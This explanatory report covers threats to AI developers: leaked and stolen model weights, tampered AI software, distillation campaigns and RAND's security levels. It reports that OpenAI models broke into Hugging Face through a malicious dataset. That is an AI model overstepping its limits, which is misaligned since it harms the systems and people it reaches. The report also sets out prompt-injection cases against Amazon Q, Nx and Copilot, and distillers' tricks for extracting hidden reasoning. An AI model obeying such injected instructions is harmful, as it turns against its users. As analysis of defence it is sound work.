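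Two earlier leaks are better known. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. In both cases the weights came from somebody the developer had trusted with them, so nobody had to break into the developer's servers.

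At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and how the companies guard against such attempts. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger everyone. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report, that few cases of stolen weights are known and that the companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

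Khanna asked about attempts as well as successes, and companies have published very little about attempts. But as his committee's senior minority member, he cannot issue a subpoena by himself, so the companies could decline to answer. In separate letters about accidents rather than theft, he asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI how they would keep control of very advanced AI, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks have also written to nine companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and two younger laboratories, asking how they detect Chinese espionage and when they alert the government, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*.

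The absence of a confirmed theft of a frontier model is much weaker evidence about states than about criminals or hobbyists. Criminals would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, and hobbyists would post it, as they did with Llama. Either would be hard to hide for long, so it is reasonable to conclude that neither group has stolen one. An intelligence service would want to keep its theft secret and could run its copy on isolated machines for years.

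### Tampered software and hijacked assistants

Attackers have been caught tampering with AI developers' software far more often than with a model's training. In December 2024 they abused the automated build system of Ultralytics, a popular free library for recognising objects in images, to add malicious code to four releases. The code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Earlier that year the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. JFrog thought security researchers had uploaded some of these to test the site.

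The Fireworks breach led to a more elaborate attack on Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some shared storage, and Fireworks exposed the key. The storage held records of programmers' sessions with Cursor's AI agent, and some of the programmers had left passwords in them. The attacker used those passwords to get into Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October he replaced the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace with a version meant to give him permanent remote access to the user's computer. It stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 people, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Anthropic's systems do not seem to have been involved.

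An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 by uploading a dataset that exploited flaws in the site's data-processing software and ran code on its servers. The agent carried out the whole attack in tens of thousands of automated actions, collecting credentials and moving through the company's internal systems over a weekend. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the attack compromised internal datasets, though the company found no sign of tampering with the public models.

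The company's staff asked a commercial frontier model to analyse the logs, but its safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran it on their own machines. People discussing Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) noted with approval that this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in house. Four months later, a House report warning American companies about Chinese open-weight models included an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

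OpenAI later announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, had carried out the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). No foreign adversary was involved, but the incident still shows that a malicious dataset can give an attacker access to a major AI platform. It also shows that Hugging Face could not identify the attacker until OpenAI came forward.

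Publicly documented cases of attackers hijacking an AI agent through its instructions have been rarer outside the laboratory. In July 2025 a hacker inserted instructions into Amazon's Q programming assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped the altered version in an official release. The instructions were badly formatted and did not work, and Amazon said no customers lost anything. In August 2025 malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, searched for AI agents on programmers' computers and instructed them to look for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack exposed more than 2,000 credentials, although it also included ordinary malicious code as a fallback.

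The clearest example of prompt injection through everyday material is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its users' email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email, which the user did not have to open, could make Copilot send out private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published in June 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers. Published cases in this area often involve a proven flaw with no confirmed victims. This pattern is hard to interpret because a successful injection looks in the logs much like the assistant's normal activity.

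Misuse is better documented, partly because it happens on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see it. NDTV Profit, drawing on Anthropic's filing, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets. Its members told the model they worked for a legitimate security company running defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the organisations it could identify.

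### Propaganda for chatbots to read

A network of websites, usually called Pravda or Portal Kombat, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 and counted 193 sites. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles annually. Few people read the sites, and the project suggested that the articles might be intended mainly for the software that collects text for AI models.

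In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study of four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were false. The chatbots mostly referred to these sites when answering obscure questions that reliable outlets had not covered.

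I think the second study better reflects what an ordinary user would see, since NewsGuard picked stories that the network was pushing. Neither study shows that the material changed a model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a bad page when a user asks a question, even if its training data was never poisoned, and that may be enough for the operators. It is not certain that they were aiming at chatbots, because flooding the web with links is also an old way to climb search engine rankings.

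### Decoys in Ukraine

In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres laid across their wings. Many observers guessed that the tyres were there to protect the planes from small explosives dropped by drones. Schuyler Moore, a former chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation in September 2024: tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. If she is right, this is an example of evasion in a real war.

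It is still unclear whether putting tyres on aircraft wings defeats targeting software. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries, and its footage shows them striking aircraft that had tyres on their wings. But human pilots were steering those drones over a video link, so the attack was not much of a test of the tyres' effect on software.

Most decoys in the war in Ukraine are meant to fool people. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, because Russian drone operators mistook them for real launchers and passed on their coordinates. Both armies now also use drones whose software keeps tracking a target on the final approach after jamming has cut the radio link. A good decoy may fool that software too, but neither army publishes how often its software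 locks on to the wrong target. Researchers have tested printed patterns designed to fool AI models, but no battlefield use of them is well documented, and people can build a plywood launcher without knowing anything about the enemy's model.

### Accusations from China

China says it is a victim as well. DeepSeek restricted new registrations in late January 2025, just as its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in the United States, because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media then quoted security specialists who had traced password-guessing attempts to internet addresses in the United States. These addresses are weak evidence of where the attackers were, since attackers routinely rent or hijack machines in other countries.

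In December 2024 China's national computer emergency centre accused an unnamed US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, one of which designs advanced materials. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulator did not publish evidence of one. The following month China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about poisoned training data but did not accuse anyone in particular.

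Chinese officials reject the American accusations too. When the House committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek's staff had infiltrated American models, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the claims "groundless" (The Washington Times, 2025). By September 2026 Beijing was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This dispute is mostly about distillation. In the state newspaper Global Times, commentators in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call American scrutiny of Chinese models a political effort to protect a lead. A political motive wouldn't make either country's accusations false.

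### What stays off the record

Victims do not always know what they have lost. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* explains that Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had touched customers' models or datasets, then corrected itself. A count of stolen-weight cases made in mid-October 2026 would have missed the only one that year. Victims who do know have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can drive away customers. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed private for more than a year.

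Court cases also overrepresent careless thieves. Prosecutors can charge someone who lives in the United States, used his own account and kept working for the company he stole from, but they can rarely arrest a foreign intelligence officer who worked from abroad. The record therefore has more insiders than intruders, which may reflect who gets caught more than who steals. The two kinds of error do not cancel out in a way that would allow an estimate of the total.

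Attribution to a state is the hardest part of these cases for outsiders to judge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published its report on Chinese models with the China committee on 20 November, and the contents page lists a classified annex. The report also relied on classified briefings, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. When Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for the Claude Code campaign, independent security researchers complained that it had not released the technical traces they needed to check its claim. Agencies and companies often have a good reason to withhold such evidence, because publishing how they identified an attacker shows the attacker what to change. Their attributions may well be right in most of these cases. But the Ding prosecution is the only American claim of AI espionage for China that has gone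 through a full trial, and the judge found the evidence of a link to the Chinese government insufficient.

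## Copying a model's abilities through its answers (distillation)

A rival can distill a stronger model using only its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer has records to study afterwards, and American companies and agencies have published more about distillation than about any other way of copying a model.

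### How one model learns from another

The distiller first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student (the model in training) can learn from the teacher (the model that answers). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV.

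The second step is to collect the answers, with as much of the reasoning as possible. Many recent models work through a problem before answering, and a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but distillers have ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Researchers have also trained a separate model to rebuild detailed reasoning from the summaries, as Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Distillation Game*.

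The last step is training. For each example, the distiller adjusts the student's weights, θ, to lower

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and answer so far; θ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. After many examples the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including on new questions that resemble the old ones.

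A teacher can also set tasks and grade the student's attempts, and training then favours the attempts that scored well. Some methods skip training, so the distiller needs no chips for it. *D-Skill* (2026) distilled a stronger model's know-how into written instructions for a weaker one, which closed 84% of the gap between the two on a single benchmark of spreadsheet work.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has tested. To distill a model, an attacker must already have another model, which they train to imitate the abilities they asked about. They must then collect more answers when the original model improves.

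Anthropic points out that developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on answers from its own R1 model and published the result. Allouah and colleagues used the distilled model as the teacher in their experiments on preventing distillation.

### What the companies found in their records

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' output, according to Just Security. Anthropic gave a fuller account the same month, covering three companies. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it also accused Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

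| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, "censorship-safe" answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent work, software engineering, long tasks |

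Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the distillers went through services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic identified the first three companies from internet addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

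Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Internet addresses alone would be weak evidence, as they were when Chinese state media used them to trace attacks on DeepSeek to the United States. Payment details and staff profiles are stronger evidence. Anthropic also stands to gain from the accusations, since its letter asked Congress to close loopholes in chip controls and penalise the Chinese laboratories.

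The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account. A programmer working with an AI agent can easily make more requests than that in a morning, so checking accounts one at a time would have caught few of them. Anthropic says it looks for the same narrow request arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

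Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of weights, but they would not help here either. Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges, but if they averaged 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, Alibaba would have received around 230 gigabytes in total, or 5 gigabytes a day. A service with a hundred million users sends out several hundred times as much text each day.

Chinese researchers' own papers provide evidence of distillation that does not depend on Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it to train smaller Qwen models. These projects show that Chinese companies train models on answers from American ones, openly and on a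 small scale, but they do not confirm the use of fraudulent accounts.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government's most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and say it saves them time and money.

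Moonshot reportedly used GPT-4o data for its Kimi-K2 model and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3. MiniMax reportedly drew on several Claude and Gemini models for its M2, and used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. By mid-2026, Z.AI had reportedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only a few of the listed models, chiefly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, existed when R1 came out, though DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain some of the later entries. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, even though that is an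 open-weight model. These may be drafting errors, and the agencies may hold much better evidence than they published, but readers can't use the lists to work out which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

The agencies' account of the method is more useful. The companies send requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and outside services that strip out identifying data. They also use a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which is cheap because the fee is flat regardless of use. If a developer blocks one route, software switches the requests to another.

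Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies tell developers to look for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses of a human working day
- unusual ratios of subscription use to paid interface use
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum
- groups of accounts that behave alike
- sudden changes in identifying data

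The agencies want developers to verify identities more strictly and share information with cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each of them. They also recommend making answers less useful to suspected distillers. A developer can vary its answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct results by inconsistent methods, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling anyone. Once it has confirmed that the activity is malicious, it can alter the answers. Another option is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output and makes it less accurate.

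### How much ability comes across

Allouah and colleagues trained a student model with about 3 billion parameters on the worked solutions of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the teacher got 87% right and the student 57%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the teacher got 62% and the student 15%. The student scored about two-thirds as high as the teacher on the word problems, but about a quarter as high on the harder competition problems.

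Those numbers come from small models, and Chinese companies train student models hundreds of times larger. A larger student starts out knowing more and can probably make better use of the solution to a hard problem. Some of a student's score may reflect what it knew before distillation, so the fractions do not measure how much it learned from the teacher.

Distillation works better when it targets a narrow skill and uses carefully chosen examples. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), researchers recorded a frontier model doing tasks on websites, discarded the poor attempts and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the remaining 2,322 recordings. On WebArena, a standard test of such work, this student model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024. It also did well on kinds of tasks absent from its training. Beating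 those models doesn't mean it matched its teacher, but a company that wants a cheap web assistant may not need it to.

The choice of teacher affects which skills a student learns. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares 0.6-billion-parameter students that three teachers trained to summarise and classify articles. The student of a teacher that reasons step by step wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1 against 71.0 for the student of a larger teacher. The larger teacher's student was best at classification, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two. A distiller therefore has reason to query several companies' models, as the agencies say the Chinese companies do.

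Anthropic's main security argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a student trains on refusals only if the distiller asks questions that the teacher refuses and keeps the refusals in the training set. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments with simulated drones and with a language model agent handling customer records. Students copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but the students of safe teachers generalized considerably worse to new tasks.

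But the teacher's refusals also keep some dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, out of the student's training data. General skills such as programming pose a greater risk, because the answers that teach a student to fix software flaws also help it find them.

### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up?

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The sources on both sides were unnamed and had an obvious stake, and neither side gave figures.

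The best evidence for the official's view is how much trouble the companies took. A company would probably not manage tens of thousands of false accounts, or redirect half its traffic within a day of a new release, for data of little value. Small amounts of data can also matter a great deal. At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. But a developer uses most of its text to build general ability, and a far smaller set of good examples to turn the model into a capable assistant or agent. Thousands of examples were enough in the Shanghai and WebArena projects.

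A distiller still needs a strong model to train, and the copied answers do not supply one. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The students in the controlled tests learned least on the hardest problems, where catching up matters most. The number of exchanges also does not track success. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's debut wiped roughly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. However, Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI. DeepSeek said in the 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 paper that it had not deliberately used OpenAI's output, though the web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

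The two sides could also be measuring different things. Public benchmarks mostly test the abilities in the table above, especially coding and agent work. Distillation could account for much of the progress on those tests but much less elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in April when he warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

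The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They are partly right. The figure covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek's own report said, excludes earlier research and experiments. But the data itself may have cost DeepSeek very little, since DeepSeek did not pay for the American companies' research. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025, those 300 million tokens would cost $4,500.

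The agencies' only claim about Beijing's role is that the government probably knew. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

A comparison of the same model trained with and without American answers would settle much of the dispute, but only the Chinese companies could run it. American developers can instead mark their answers. In the older method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on the answers picks up this preference, which the developer can later test for. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, propose a version that uses a stand-in for the student to choose the marks. All six accused companies publish the weights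 of some of their models, so the developer can read those models' token probabilities directly, which makes the test easier. Anthropic did not mention such a test in its February account.

### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laws on copyright, trade secrets and hacking fit it poorly. It most clearly breaches contracts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their output to build competing models. No court has decided a trade secret case against a Chinese developer over distillation.

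In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. The NSA, CISA and FBI also acknowledge that the technique is standard, but that does not excuse the fraudulent accounts. Chinese developers seem to see a difference too, since they have asked their industry regulator to clarify the line between ordinary use of a foreign model and organised collection for training.

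Sanctions could come sooner than a court ruling. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that crosses into theft. Bessent did not say when distillation becomes theft. The pending House bill on model theft would set the threshold at getting around access controls. The Chinese embassy called the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

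Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, but Anthropic says antitrust rules make this hard and has asked Congress for help. Music publishers, meanwhile, are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, in one case for more than $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this is fair use. Distillation and the lyrics cases differ legally because copyright covers lyrics but not a model's answers. Still, Chinese officials can fairly ask why training on other people's work without permission is theft in one case and not in the other.

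### What the defences cost honest users

Allouah and colleagues measured the cost of two defences that change the teacher's answers. Antidistillation sampling, an earlier method, steers the teacher away from words that would help a student learn. Their own method, Product-of-Experts, is cheaper. It mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model that stands in for the student:

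p(released) ∝ p(teacher)^(1−γ) × p(stand-in)^γ

If the teacher gives the better of two possible next words a probability of 80% and the stand-in gives it 20%, the defended model with γ at 0.65 picks that word only about 40% of the time. The defence therefore changes the output most where the teacher has an ability the student lacks.

The table gives the results on the school problems. An ordinary student trains on every answer equally. An adaptive student first estimates how much each answer would improve its results on some test problems, then gives the more useful answers more weight.

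| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Both defences look strong against an ordinary student, but they lower an adaptive student's accuracy by only five to eight points, while honest users lose about five points of accuracy and wait longer for every answer. On the competition problems, the adaptive student fell from 15% to 13% with either defence. The first defence also sometimes fills the reasoning with obvious rubbish, such as one word repeated many times, which an adaptive student learns to ignore. Allouah and colleagues regard these results as the least an attacker could achieve, because their student only reweighted answers it already had.

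Rewriting the teacher's reasoning after it is generated has worked better as a defence, at least against students that do not adapt. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that this lowered the scores of two students that were already capable before training. Telling the teacher to write less useful reasoning made almost no difference. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can also badly damage the reasoning for human readers, including people who check a model's working for errors.

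How well a defence against distillation works depends heavily on how many queries the attacker can make and what the developer's interface allows. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence should state the limit it assumes on the attacker's queries and distinct prompts. It also compares a plain interface with one that lets customers write the start of the model's answer. Honest customers use this feature to control the format, and removing it would make that harder for them.

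One of the agencies' recommendations, limiting the depth of a model's reasoning, may help the distiller. In the web-agent experiments, cutting the teacher's reasoning budget improved the recordings and made them cheaper to produce. Hard mathematics may be different, but limiting reasoning is not a reliable defence.

Developers can spare most customers by applying these measures only to suspicious accounts, as the agencies recommend, but some of those accounts will belong to honest users. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and about 100,000 belonging to honest users. A business whose agents run overnight, or a university group testing a model with thousands of similar prompts, would show some of the signs on the agencies' list.

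Those users might never find out, because the agencies advise against telling suspects that they are getting a weaker model or altered answers. The agencies do say developers should inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a developer can do that only if it knows which accounts belong to them. Distillers already check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures, while a small firm that has paid for the best model has little reason to test whether it is getting it.

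## Expert ratings of how well AI companies are protected

Outsiders cannot directly measure how hard it would be to steal a frontier model's weights, so governments and journalists rely on expert judgement. The experts mostly use two scales from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. One grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and the other grades defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5.

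### How RAND gathered its judgements

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at such organisations, so more than half had ties to the companies whose security was being assessed. These experts know the systems best, but they may also care how the results make the industry look.

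RAND's researchers listed the routes an attacker could take to a model's weights. They kept a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. They also kept a few that several experts said attackers had used in secret. This left 38 routes in nine groups.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the owner has not updated |
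| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a flaw in the software that checks who is logging in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Tampering with machine learning software, distillation |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off |
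| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device, an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired |

The list leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, because they rarely help anyone steal weights. A company could therefore reach a high security level and still run models that outsiders can corrupt or hijack.

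For each route, experts estimated the chance that one operation by each class of attacker would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. RAND revised the scores over several rounds and then held workshops where experts could debate them in person. Since some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average.

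### One route, five attackers

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. An attacker who finds one in a program that an AI company uses can break into a machine there even if the company installs every update on time. The table gives RAND's definition of each class of attacker and, in the last column, RAND's estimate of that class's chance of finding and using a zero-day.

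| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 20–40% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 60–80% |
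| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Over 80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Over 80% |

The biggest jump is between the lone professional and the syndicate. Above the syndicate, the classes differ mostly in their supply of zero-days. RAND scored having many zero-days on hand as a separate route, at 20–40% for a syndicate, 60–80% for OC4 and over 80% for OC5. A state with such a stock can use it against many targets, so each new operation costs much less than developing the attack from scratch.

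These percentages estimate the chance that one step brings an attacker closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing a model. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, well below the security OpenAI or Anthropic now have. A theft that needed four steps, each with an 80% chance, would succeed only 41% of the time if the steps were independent. But states can try repeatedly, and RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a step had a 20% chance, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance that at least one worked.

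Some routes are realistic only for states. RAND estimates that criminals have less than a 20% chance of getting an agent hired at the target company, compared with 40–60% for OC4 and more than 80% for OC5. It puts the chance of a successful military takeover of the site at 20–40% for OC5 and below 20% for everyone else. By the scores in the table, nine routes are out of reach for the three lower classes but not for states, although the report's text gives the total as eight.

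The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, wiretaps and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about state attackers than about criminals. Most agreed that nobody could be confident of the estimates for AI-specific attack routes.

### What each security level adds

A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker (OC3 for SL3, for example). The scale first requires defences against an attack route at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of using it. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

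SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, access logs and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, stores its encryption keys in a dedicated system, and has outsiders test its defences. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and it calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

SL3 adds defences against insiders. Authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs an insider threat programme and sets up decoy systems to expose intruders. It also has two independent layers of security, because RAND tells defenders at this level to assume that the attacker already has a zero-day or an accomplice inside the company. The company scrutinises its suppliers too, including those that provide its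 air conditioning.

At SL4, the company isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The calculations on compressed weights also support this limit. The company adds confidential computing where available and bans personal devices near the equipment. The hardware needs a source-code audit.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Work on an SL5 standard and on secure data centres has followed, including RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. Its design has limited connectivity and fixed software, which make it unsuitable for general use.

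RAND offered the levels as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The levels apply to individual systems rather than whole companies. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and copies that customers run on their own premises. A developer could well protect an unreleased model better than one it serves to millions of people, and a single rating for the whole company would not show the difference.

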